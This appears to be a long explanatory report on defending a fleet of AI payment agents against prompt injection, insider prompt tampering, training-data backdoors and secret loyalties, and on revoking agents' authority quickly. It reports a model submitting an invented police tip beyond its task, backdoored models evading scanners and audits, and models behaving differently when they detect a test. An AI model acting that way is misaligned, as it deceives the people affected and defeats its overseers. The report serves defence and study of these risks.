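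The newest comparable figures come from HARDE's experiments on AgentDyn in September 2026. Attacks succeeded 13.1% of the time against an undefended agent running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and 1.6% of the time or less with HARDE. The 13.1% is best compared with CAISI's 11%, since both measure attacks that nobody had developed for the model being tested. Defences tested only on fixed attacks do worse against attackers who adapt to them, and neither HARDE's results nor DriftNet's include such attackers.

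A monitor that compares each agent with the rest of the fleet can find one odd agent, but if the same text has misled most of them, the agents it didn't mislead will look unusual. The company should therefore also compare the fleet with its own past behavior. A monitor built on the same model as the agents might be misled by the same text. In HARDE's main test, one model was both agent and monitor and still stopped nearly all the attacks, so sharing a model doesn't always make monitoring fail. A different model still seems safer, and a bank account register is safer still because the wording of an invoice can't affect it.

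### A false tip to the police

Monitoring can also fail when there is no attacker. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented witness account of an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) discloses several incidents, including this one.

The model's assignment was to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about a murder and had a form for tips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but hadn't ruled out submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched "the description", although the page contained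 no description.

The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Detection accounted for 72 of the 81 days, and Anthropic took another nine to tell the police.

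The logs contained the evidence from the start, but a person or an automated system had to look for it. Anthropic had acknowledged in August that it monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. If the invoice company reviewed a random 1% of its payments, it would have less than a 10% chance of including any of the day's ten hijacked payments.

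The tip would also have been hard for many monitors to recognise. No outside text had taken over the model, so there was no planted instruction to find, and filling in a web form is normal. A monitor would have needed to notice that the model was claiming to be a witness. Even if Anthropic's September scan included the run, it might have missed the tip, because the company was looking for break-ins and anyone may use a public form.

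Anthropic considers the real-world impact of the incidents minimal, but it has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. For some high-risk tests, it had already introduced a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

If ten hijacked payments a day, each of €4,900, went unnoticed for 72 days, the invoice company would lose about €3.5 million. It would probably learn of the problem sooner than Anthropic did, because unpaid suppliers send reminders. The company should therefore check every reminder for a bill that its records list as paid. This check would miss inflated bills that the company had paid in full, because those suppliers would have no reason to complain.

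## What if an insider redirects the agents?

Suppose an engineer at the invoice company updates the agents' system prompt as part of her job. In one new line, she tells the agents to treat invoices from supplier 7340 as emergency repairs, which the company pays for without a purchase order. Supplier 7340 is her brother's shell company, and it passed the company's routine check last month. She then adds the new prompt's hash to the approved list, which is also part of her job.

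The next morning every agent has a genuine certificate and a measurement that matches the list. The finance system issues release codes for the brother's invoices because he is a registered supplier and each bill is under €5,000. Methods that trace an action to its source also detect nothing wrong, since they generally treat the system prompt as trustworthy. A monitor that compares agents with one another flags none of them, because all 2,000 are doing the same thing. If the brother sends 20 invoices a day for €4,900 each, he collects €98,000 a day from 0.02% of the payments.

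All of these checks compare the agents with something the engineer is allowed to edit, so the company has to control those edits to stop her.

### The unauthorised change to Grok

A change of this kind caused a public scandal at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in May 2025. Its chatbot Grok began telling users of the social network X about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something else. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the company's explanation that someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The modification directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever made it had circumvented xAI's review process for prompt changes.

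xAI reversed the change and promised extra checks to keep employees from modifying the prompt without review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). It also promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out that xAI didn't disclose what had happened to the staff involved.

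Outsiders have only xAI's word that nobody in charge had approved the change. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February. The extra checks at least address the fault xAI described, which was that an employee could skip the review.

Publishing the prompts makes a change easier to notice but doesn't prevent it. In July 2025 xAI itself told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes the complaints that followed, which came after the instruction was already in use. Users noticed the May change because the answers were so out of place, but hardly anyone would notice a line about supplier 7340.

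### The two-person rule

The US Air Force does not let anyone work alone on a nuclear weapon. Its *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) requires at least two authorised people to be present for any task in certain areas, called no-lone zones. Missile silos also enforce the rule physically, with two launch keys too far apart for one person to turn both (*Two-man rule*).

Both members of the team must have the right training, know the task's safety requirements, and be able to recognise a wrong act promptly. If one starts to do something unauthorised, the other must step in immediately. The guard who controls entry to a zone can't form a team with someone inside it. A violation occurs as soon as a lone person could tamper with a weapon, even if they don't. The Air Force allows exceptions in emergencies that immediately threaten people or the weapon, but war exercises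 don't count.

Two unreliable people could still defeat the rule together, so the Pentagon also screens people for reliability. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) keeps the number of sensitive posts to a minimum and requires continuous evaluation of everyone who holds one. Members must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that may affect reliability, and they agree to let officials review their medical, police, employment and credit records. An official can suspend someone from nuclear duties without starting permanent removal, which makes it easier to act on a doubt.

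The invoice company can require a second approver for every change to a prompt, a tool or a signing key. The server that loads the prompt should refuse to start the agents unless it finds valid signatures from two different people. An engineer who skipped the review then couldn't run any agents on the new prompt. This check doesn't require the company to read its engineers' medical records, which would be hard to justify and illegal in many countries.

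The same rule has to cover the list of approvers and the software that checks the signatures. Otherwise the engineer could register a second account and approve her own change. The reviewer must also know enough to ask why supplier 7340 needs an exception. If both engineers leave the work to copies of the same coding agent, the change may get only one real review despite having two signatures.

Two-person control takes much less staff time for configuration changes than for payments. If the company makes ten changes a day and each review takes 15 minutes, the second approver spends two and a half hours a day reviewing changes that govern all 100,000 payments. For emergencies, the company could let one person suspend agents or narrow their permissions, but require two people to restore the agents or widen their permissions.

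### Three of five key holders

Some powers, such as replacing the key that signs every agent's certificate, are too dangerous to entrust even to two people. The company could give five people a key each and require any three to approve. In the simplest version, each holder signs the request separately and the server counts the valid signatures, which also provide a record of who approved.

Adi Shamir described another method in 1979, for a secret that has to stay hidden until enough people agree to use it. The company picks a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number and gives each holder one point on the curve:

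f(x) = s + ax + bx²

One way to split a secret s is to give each holder a point, with a different nonzero x, on the parabola y = s + ax + bx², where a and b are random. Any three points determine the parabola and therefore s, but two points leave every value of s equally possible. (The real calculation uses whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime.) However, the holders have to reassemble the secret on one computer to use it, and anyone who controls that computer can copy it.

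A higher threshold makes misuse harder, but it also makes it more likely that the company can't act when it needs to. Suppose each holder is corrupt with probability 2% and unavailable with probability 10%, and all of these events are independent. The chance that at least k of n holders are corrupt is:

P(misuse) = Σ C(n, i) × 0.02ⁱ × 0.98ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from k to n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. For three of five, the first term is 10 × 0.02³ × 0.98², or 0.0077%, and the other two terms add very little. A lockout happens if three or more holders are unavailable, and the same formula gives its probability with 10% in place of 2%.

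| Approvals needed | Chance that enough holders are corrupt | Chance of a lockout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.04% | 19% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.12% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.00008% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.0000003% | 41% |

Requiring signatures from three of five holders makes both insider redirection and a lockout less likely than relying on a single holder or requiring two of two. Spare holders can cover for absent ones, which reduces lockouts. Requiring all five would lock the company out two times in five. A corrupt holder can also refuse to sign, and counting those refusals as absences raises the chance of a lockout with three of five to 1.4%.

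The calculation assumes the five holders act independently, but they probably work together. Suppose a corrupt holder asks the honest ones to join in, and each has a 20% chance of agreeing. The chance of getting three signatures rises from 0.008% to about 1.9%, almost the same as the risk of trusting a single person. Other shared causes also raise the risk. If there is a 0.5% chance that one manager can pressure all five holders, or that one stolen laptop image exposes all five keys, the chance of misuse is at least 0.5%, however many of the five must sign.

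The company should therefore choose holders who have little in common. They should work in different departments, report to different managers and use different devices, and perhaps one or two should come from outside the company. Choosing holders this way matters more than raising the threshold from three to four.

### Logs that can't be rewritten unnoticed

If three holders conspire, the company will want a record they can't delete, such as an append-only log, which allows new entries but no changes to old ones. The entry for each configuration change might contain the hash of the new prompt, the names and signatures of those who proposed and approved the change, and the time.

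Most such logs use a hash tree. With eight entries, it works like this:

1. The log server hashes each entry, giving H₁ to H₈.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, so H₁₂ = H(H₁ ‖ H₂), and so on up to H₇₈.
3. It does the same with those four hashes to get H₁₂₃₄ and H₅₆₇₈, and again to get a single hash, the root.
4. It signs the root and sends it to an outside auditor.

Changing any entry would change the root. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the company gives the auditor the entry along with H₄, H₁₂ and H₅₆₇₈. The auditor hashes the entry, combines the result with those three hashes and compares the final value with the signed root. Proving this for a log of a million entries takes only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A similar short proof shows that today's log contains all of last week's entries in the same order, with new ones only at the end. Web browsers already rely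 on such logs, in a system called Certificate Transparency, to help expose wrongly issued website certificates.

The auditor can't tell from the tree whether the company left a change out of the log. The server that loads the prompts can guard against this by refusing any prompt without proof that it is in the log. A dishonest company might also keep two logs and show the auditor the clean one. The server should therefore accept only roots that the auditor has countersigned.

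The Air Force's wire seals have a similar purpose. A broken seal is evidence that someone may have opened a cover or moved a switch, and the people who store the seals are not allowed to install them. The invoice company should likewise not give its engineers access to the key that signs the log.

The log would record the engineer's change correctly, with her name, but it wouldn't stop her from making it. If the auditor read the log every Monday and she made the change on Monday afternoon, her brother would have about €686,000 before anyone saw the entry. The company could make every change wait a day after it is logged before it takes effect, which would give reviewers time to object but would also delay repairs. The log may still deter her, since she knows that she can't remove the evidence.

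### Triggers hidden by training

An insider who works on the model itself can redirect the agents without changing the prompt. This person might work for the model's developer, or for the invoice company if it fine-tunes a model (trains it further on the company's own examples). The insider can add poisoned examples to the training data to create a backdoor, perhaps triggered by a reference number on an invoice. If the company then approves the model, every copy will contain the backdoor and still match the approved hash.

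Poisoning a model can take surprisingly few examples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this on 72 models trained from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when the training data included 250 such documents, but none did with 100.

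The same 250 documents poisoned both the smallest and the largest models, even though the largest were trained on over 20 times as much clean text. The documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. People had generally assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned models to answer harmful requests after a trigger, where the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data.

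Models learn to produce gibberish easily, so 250 examples may be too few to teach a behaviour more useful to a thief. Models of 13 billion parameters are also small by current standards. In experiments with a different trigger, which made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. Even so, an insider who prepares the training data has a much easier task than an outsider, because she can add several thousand examples as easily as 250.

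### Searching for an unknown trigger

An operator who suspects a backdoor doesn't know what the trigger is. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for three signs:

- When given fragments of the template that wraps each message, a poisoned model tends to repeat parts of its poisoned training data, sometimes including the trigger.
- The trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, and the output becomes much less random.
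- Incomplete versions of the trigger often work too, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

The scanner extracts memorised text from the model, then ranks pieces of it by how strongly they show these signs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags one in ten would still raise no false alarms about a quarter of the time. Microsoft says the scanner needs the model's files and works best when the trigger always produces the same output. A backdoor that picks a different plausible excuse for each bad payment would be harder to find.

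The results of *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, July 2026), a benchmark of about 800 poisoned models, are less encouraging. It assumes that the defender has the weights and knows what behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. Three automated searches for the trigger never found it. They instead found jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor.

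A simpler method did recover the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. It tested about 24,000 candidate strings one by one and ranked them by how often they caused the bad behaviour. However, Hughes and colleagues had put the real trigger among the candidates, so the result shows that a defender can recognise a trigger, which is easier than finding one. For a two-token trigger, the same vocabulary would give about 576 million pairs to test. They conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor, but they also found that poisoned models are often unusually easy to jailbreak, which is a useful warning sign.

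The newest of these methods doesn't need to guess the trigger or the behaviour. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the imitation never learns the hidden behaviour. They then give both models other prompts and add up the differences over all layers:

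score(x) = Σ ‖h_imitation(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

In one test, the suspect model quoted Voldemort to users who seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. Its internal activity at one layer was similar to a comparison model's when the prompt was about baking a cake, but differed sharply on obsessive fan messages. The difference was also somewhat larger for prompts merely close to the subject, which gives an investigator a clue about where to look.

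The method flagged all eight poisoned models in the test. On average, prompts with the trigger scored between 5 and 67 standard deviations above ordinary ones. Haselhorst and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows the method and trains the poisoned model to stay close to the public one. They found that this hid the signal only by weakening the backdoor. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger has to rely on prompts that are close to it, and for one model those scored less than one standard deviation above normal. Someone also has to read and interpret the output, which is a ranked list of prompts.

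Microsoft's scanner and the imitation method both require the weights, so a company that rents a closed model can't use them. It could still test candidate trigger strings through ordinary queries. But testing 24,000 strings on 150 prompts each, roughly as Hughes and colleagues did, would take 3.6 million queries and would find nothing if the trigger wasn't among the candidates. Beyond that, the company has to rely on the provider.

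### Secret loyalties

A backdoor makes a model perform a specific act when a specific trigger appears. A model with a secret loyalty instead favours one person or organisation in whatever way the situation allows, while otherwise behaving normally. For example, an invoice agent might settle every close dispute in one supplier's favour without any single payment looking wrong.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built test models with a limited form of this. They trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 to encourage extreme acts, such as sabotage, when the user already held extreme views and the act would help one particular politician. The models did so in about 70% of such conversations, and in at most 1% when the politician was someone else.

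The researchers audited the models only by talking to them. Among other techniques, they asked the models directly about hidden loyalties, started their answers for them, and had them write both sides of a dialogue. Auditors who didn't know the politician's name found no signs of the loyalty in 3,150 answers, even when they knew what kind of user set off the behaviour. Those who knew the name found signs in up to 17% of answers with the best technique. An automated auditing agent could reliably tell the loyal models from normal ones only when it knew both the name and the conditions.

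These models may have been harder to catch because their loyalty was so narrow and often failed to appear in unfamiliar conversations. A loyalty useful to an attacker would probably have to appear more often. Installing the loyalty in these models also took about 60,000 training examples, compared with fewer than 1,000 for a simple trigger phrase in the same model.

Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had a small Claude model rate 100 random training conversations for how worrying they were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, seven conversations got the highest rating, and five of them were poisoned. When 3.1% was poisoned, three got the highest rating, and one of them was poisoned. These counts are small, but a single suspicious example is enough to start an investigation. Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that more careful attackers may be able to make poisoned data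 that looks harmless.

The invoice company could test for favouritism by giving the agents identical disputes with the suppliers' names swapped. It would need to repeat each test because the model's answers vary. Testing 5,000 suppliers on 20 kinds of dispute, 20 times each, would take two million runs, so the company would do better to start with suppliers connected to the people who trained the model.

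Any such test assumes that the model behaves the same in a test as at work. A model can look for signs of a test, such as unrealistic names, and misbehave only when it finds none. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A clean result is weak evidence if the model has detected signs of a test. Copying real invoices into the test, with their original names and layout, should make the evidence somewhat stronger.

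### Treating the model as an insider

Since nobody can yet rule out a hidden behaviour, a company could assume that its model has one. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, proposed this in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026). He argues that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or come under someone else's control, though he doesn't claim that models are malicious. He adds that companies have decades of experience with employees who pose the same risks.

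Nadella would therefore keep the controls on what a model can access and do outside the model, where it can't tamper with them. Every meaningful action should leave tamper-proof evidence that people can read. No important outcome should depend on a single model, and no model should check its own work or control the evidence about its own behaviour. An authorised person should be able to stop a model mid-task. He also wants companies to disclose failures to the people affected. He thinks models should show their reasoning, but that nobody should depend on it, because it may not be the reasoning they used. Using one opaque model to watch another can leave a company with what he calls "nested black boxes".

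For the invoice fleet, this approach makes some hidden triggers much less dangerous. If the gateway pays only registered accounts and checks each amount against a purchase order, an agent with a backdoor can't send €4,900 to a stranger, whatever the trigger was. Matsuoka, who considers a scenario in which one message activates a dormant rule in a whole fleet at once, also recommends controls outside the agents, including backups that the agents can't alter. He found no public record of a complete attack of this kind, though researchers have demonstrated the separate parts.

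The proposal helps less against favouritism within the rules, because outside controls can't distinguish a fair decision on a disputed bill from a biased one. Someone also has to manage those controls, and editing the gateway's rules would help the engineer with the shell company as much as editing the agents' prompt. Nadella also has a commercial interest in the question, since Microsoft sells both access to models and tools for controlling them.

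### When the leaders give the order

Two-person approval, key holders and logs protect the company's leaders from its staff, but the leaders may misuse the agents themselves. If the finance director has the agents pay a company he owns, he has hijacked them under any sensible set of rules, because such rules wouldn't give him authority over payments to himself. A chief executive who can rewrite the rules is a harder case. The two-person rule for nuclear weapons similarly doesn't constrain the US president, who can order their use without anyone else's approval.

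One position is that agents should follow whoever holds authority under the organisation's rules, and that boards, auditors and courts should deal with abuses. A strong practical argument for this is that an agent that judges whether its superiors are legitimate gives attackers another way to hijack it. For example, a thief could write on an invoice that the finance director is under arrest and that payments must go to a police account. Courts can also hear both sides and correct their mistakes, while an agent sees only what is in its context.

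Others reply that courts act after the event, and that leaders have always needed other people to carry out their orders. An accounts clerk who received 20 strange invoices a day might refuse to pay them or tell a journalist. A fleet of agents that obeys every properly signed order removes that obstacle. The stakes are much higher when the fleet belongs to a government or an army. Lamerton and Roger cite Tom Davidson and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that AI systems secretly loyal to an institution's leaders could help a small group seize power.

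A compromise is to train models to refuse a short list of plainly illegal orders, whoever gives them. This would stop some of the worst abuses, but it gives the developer who writes the list and trains the model power over its customers' agents. The developer's own insiders or leaders could misuse that power. In July 2025, xAI itself, not a rogue employee, told Grok to assume media bias, and users who disliked the instruction had no say in it.

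For the invoice company, it seems better to give some of the keys to people outside management. Managers could hold two of the five keys, two outside directors could hold one each, and the external auditor could hold the last. Managers would then need at least one outsider to change the payment rules. Replacing a key holder should also take three signatures, or the chief executive could appoint friends. A government could try giving keys to judges or members of the legislature. It is much less certain that they could assess an order quickly enough in a crisis, and a leader prepared to seize power might also be prepared to arrest them.

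## How quickly can an agent's authority be withdrawn?

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. The company noticed the first large transfers and tried to shut the thieves out, but money kept leaving for almost four hours. The thieves had obtained valid permissions, and Binance had no ready procedure for cancelling them.

### The Binance theft

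*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the incident report Binance published on 3 November. In June an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance detected the infection, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but by then the attackers knew what he worked on and with whom. In September the attackers offered another engineer a job at an invented company. After several interviews, he downloaded a coding test that contained malware.

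On 20 October the attackers used this engineer's computer, "together with an internal AI tool", to take control of two wallet developers' systems. They also found a token that could deploy containers (packaged programs) on Binance's servers, according to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026). Nine days later they used stolen credentials to deploy a malicious script, which gave them access to the service that signs transactions for Binance's wallets.

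Binance's report, which Greig (2026) quotes in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques. That means the tool helped people who had already broken in. The phrase isn't evidence that an AI agent acted on its own, and it doesn't specify what the tool was or how the attackers used it.

The timeline of the theft below is in Coordinated Universal Time. The 20:20 entry comes from Onchain Diary's blockchain analysis, *Binance Hack*. The next two come from the security firm Blockaid, whose analysis appears in Chinese in FintecDaily's *深度复盘币安 55 亿美元被盗案* (2026).

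| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:05 to 20:09 | The thieves move 233.46 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, out of five wallets |
| 20:20 | They delegate control of one of Binance's largest Ethereum wallets to their own program |
| 20:24 | A single transaction takes about $2.5 billion from that wallet |
| By 20:26 | Blockaid's monitoring system raises an alarm |
| 23:56 | The last unauthorised transfer goes through |
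| 00:10 | Binance finishes cancelling the delegation on one wallet |

Binance detected the theft fairly quickly. Its staff were trying to lock down the system and freeze withdrawals while the thieves were still at work, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026). But suspending withdrawals closed only the route that customers use. The thieves had used EIP-7702, an Ethereum feature that lets an account hand some of its powers to a program, and that program could move money without going through Binance's withdrawal system.

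Cutting the thieves off from the signing service wouldn't have been enough either, because a delegation of this kind stays in force until the account signs a replacement. Binance had split the signing of transactions across several systems, so no single key could cancel the delegations immediately. Splitting a key is a good defence against theft, but here it slowed the defenders. Greig reports that Binance lost time because, during the attack, it had to invent procedures for revoking access.

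Blockaid concluded that the thieves had a copy of the wallet's private key, while Binance's *Security Incident Update*, from the following morning, reports no evidence of a leaked key. Blockchain records can't show which account is right, because a signature looks the same whether a thief makes it with a stolen key or gets the signing service to make it. Binance can see its own servers, so its account seems more likely, although its findings are preliminary and outside experts have yet to review them. The right response depends on what happened, because a company can block access to a signing service, but nobody can take back a copied key. If the key was copied, the owner has to move the money to a new wallet before the thief does.

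The thieves took the XRP 15 minutes before they set up the delegation on the large wallet. If Binance could have shut down all signing within those 15 minutes, it would have kept the $2.5 billion. The issuers of some cryptocurrencies can freeze coins in anyone's wallet, and by 3 November they and other platforms had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total.

### Ways to cancel a credential

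Revocation means withdrawing a credential before it expires. Notice of the withdrawal has to reach any service that checks credentials, such as the invoice company's payment gateway, and the methods differ mainly in how long that takes.

In the oldest method, the server that issues certificates publishes a signed list of the serial numbers of cancelled ones. The gateway downloads the list at intervals and rejects any certificate on it. If it does this once an hour, a cancelled certificate may keep working for up to an hour. Lists can also grow suddenly. In 2014, a bug called Heartbleed exposed the private keys of many web servers, and one issuer's list grew from about 22 kilobytes to almost five megabytes as its customers replaced their certificates.

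In an online status check, the gateway checks with the issuer that a credential is still valid when the agent uses it. The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) does this for certificates, and OAuth token introspection does something similar for tokens. The answer can be up to date, but many systems save time by storing answers for hours or days, so a revoked credential can keep working until the stored answer expires.

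A third approach is to issue credentials that expire so soon that there is little need to cancel them. To withdraw an agent's authority, the issuer stops renewing its credentials. But someone has to tell the issuer to stop, or a hijacked agent will keep receiving new ones.

The issuer can also notify every service as soon as something changes. The OpenID Foundation finished a standard for this in 2025, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, which defines messages such as "this session is revoked". Microsoft uses the same approach in its business cloud, where it lets some tokens last up to 28 hours because its services are notified if an administrator disables the account. Microsoft warns that these notifications can take up to 15 minutes to arrive. They can also get lost, so a service that relies on them should check regularly that it hasn't missed any.

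The invoice company makes few enough payments that the gateway can easily check the status of the agent's credential before each one and doesn't need to store the results.

### When a status check gets no answer

For years, web browsers used online checks but usually loaded the page anyway if no answer came, a practice called soft-fail. Browser makers chose this because status servers sometimes broke down and hotel Wi-Fi often blocked the check until the guest had logged in. Refusing to load the page would have cut people off from good websites.

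However, a thief with a website's stolen certificate normally has to intercept a victim's connection to use it, and anyone who can do that can also block the status check. Adam Langley, an engineer who worked on Google's Chrome browser, compared soft-fail checks to a seat belt that snaps in a crash, because they worked nearly all the time but failed when an attacker was present (*Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL*, 2012).

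Chrome stopped making most of these checks and began to receive a short list of important revocations through its own updates. Firefox now uses a more complete system, CRLite, which compresses nearly all the web's revocations into downloads of about 300 kilobytes a day, so the browser can check a certificate without contacting anyone. In August 2025 Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer of web certificates, closed its status service, which had handled about 340 billion requests a month at its peak. It did so partly because each request could reveal which website someone was visiting. It has since begun to offer certificates that last about six days. The industry is also cutting the maximum lifetime of ordinary web certificates, from 398 days in early 2026 to 47 days by March 2029.

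Unlike the browser makers, the invoice company should have its gateway refuse any payment whose status it can't confirm, because a delayed invoice is a much smaller problem than a web that stops working. But this makes the status server a target, since knocking it out would stop every payment. The company would need several copies in different places.

### The cost of each minute

If a hijacked agent does damage at a steady rate, the loss is roughly:

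loss = rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to take effect)

Suppose the invoice company's gateway enforces the limit of €5,000 per payment but has no limit on the number of payments, and a hijacked agent starts to make 10 a minute at the full amount. It sends out €50,000 a minute. A monitor takes 10 minutes to notice, and the employee on duty takes 5 minutes to decide to cancel the agent's authority. The loss then depends on how the company revokes it:

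| Method | Longest time to take effect | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Let a 60-minute token expire | 60 minutes | €3.75 million |
| Push a message that may be 15 minutes late | 15 minutes | €1.5 million |
| Let a 5-minute token expire | 5 minutes | €1 million |
| Check the status before every payment | Almost none | €750,000 |

The figures for expiring tokens assume that the agent renewed its token just before the company acted. On average, a token would have half its life left, which gives €2.25 million for the 60-minute token and €875,000 for the 5-minute one.

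Services often accept a token for a short time after it expires, in case their clocks differ. Microsoft's standard .NET library for checking tokens allows five minutes by default. With that setting, a five-minute token can work for ten minutes, and the largest possible loss rises to €1.25 million. An operator that shortens its tokens should shorten this allowance too.

Renewing 2,000 tokens every five minutes takes only about seven requests a second. But the fleet stops within minutes if the issuing server fails, whereas agents with 60-minute tokens could keep working during a short outage.

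Beyond this point, faster revocation doesn't save much. Even with instant revocation, the company would lose €750,000 while noticing the problem and deciding what to do. It could save more by changing the other parts of the formula. If the gateway allowed each agent only its usual 50 payments a day, the hijacked agent would reach the limit after five minutes, before the monitor detected anything, and the company would have lost €250,000.

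The gateway could also hold each payment for a while before sending it to the bank. If the company cancels held payments along with the agent's authority, the formula becomes:

loss = rate × max(0, detect + decide + take effect − hold)

With a 5-minute token, the three stages take at most 20 minutes, so a 30-minute hold on payments would prevent any loss. With a 60-minute token, the same hold would still leave a loss of €2.25 million. Few suppliers would notice a half-hour delay in payment.

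Real attackers don't steal at a steady rate. Binance lost an average of $27 million a minute, but about $2.5 billion went in one transaction, so a limit on the size of each transfer would have mattered more than withdrawing authority a few minutes sooner. In a slower theft, an agent that diverts one €5,000 payment a day and goes unnoticed for 72 days costs the company €360,000, whether its access tokens last 5 minutes or 60.

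### What a cancelled token leaves behind

Cancelling the agent's own token is only the start. The thieves at Binance had used their access to create a second permission, the delegation, which didn't depend on the first. A hijacked invoice agent could leave several things like that:

- Tokens it has passed to other agents. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* doesn't link a new token to the one an agent exchanged for it, so cancelling the first may leave the second working. Macaroons are easier to cancel. Every narrowed copy still begins with the original identifier, so the gateway can refuse "payment 88213" and all copies fail at once.
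- Open connections. Many services check a certificate when a connection begins and not again. An agent that connected to the database at nine may still be reading from it at noon, long after its certificate expired. The company has to close the connection itself.
- Queued jobs. The agent may have scheduled payments for tonight, or a task that starts another agent tomorrow. These will often run under the scheduler's own account, which nobody has cancelled.
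- Payments already with the bank. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to let customers send instant transfers, which arrive within 10 seconds and normally can't be recalled.
- Changes to shared records, such as a new account number in the supplier register. Honest agents will go on using it.
- Secrets the agent has read. A thief who has copied a password doesn't need the agent any more.
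- Its memory, and anything it has written into other agents' memories, as in the AgentCorruption attack.

To find all of this, the company needs the delegation chain and a log of everything each agent created or changed. The log should be ready before an attack and searchable, so that someone can type in "0417" and get the list. If the company has to search 20 systems by hand, the withdrawal will take hours to take effect, however short-lived its tokens are.

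No such list can cover what attackers have already learned. In June, Binance promptly replaced the first engineer's computer and credentials, but the attackers still knew his colleagues' names.

### Stopping the whole fleet

If one forged invoice can mislead many copies of the same model, the company may have to stop all 2,000 agents before it knows which ones have been hijacked. If all of them were hijacked and each made 10 payments a minute, they would send out €100 million a minute.

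The company shouldn't rely on sending the agents a message that tells them to stop. A hijacked agent may ignore the message, and a forged one could stop honest agents. The switch belongs in systems that the agents can't influence. There are several places for it:

1. At the payment gateway, a single setting can refuse all requests. It takes effect at once, whatever tokens the agents hold, and leaves them running so that investigators can copy their memory.
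2. At the identity server, the company can stop renewing certificates. This covers every service the agents use, including email and the supplier register, but only as the old certificates expire.
3. At the model, the company can cut off output, so the agents can't decide on anything new. Jobs already in a queue will still run.
4. On the machines, it can shut down the agents' processes. This also closes their connections, but it destroys whatever evidence was only in working memory.

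It makes sense to use them in roughly this order, and to have a similar gateway for any other tool that can do serious harm. All of them work only if the company can still reach the relevant system, which it can't do with every agent.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a switch of the third kind, a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October that year, after a research model gained limited internet access.

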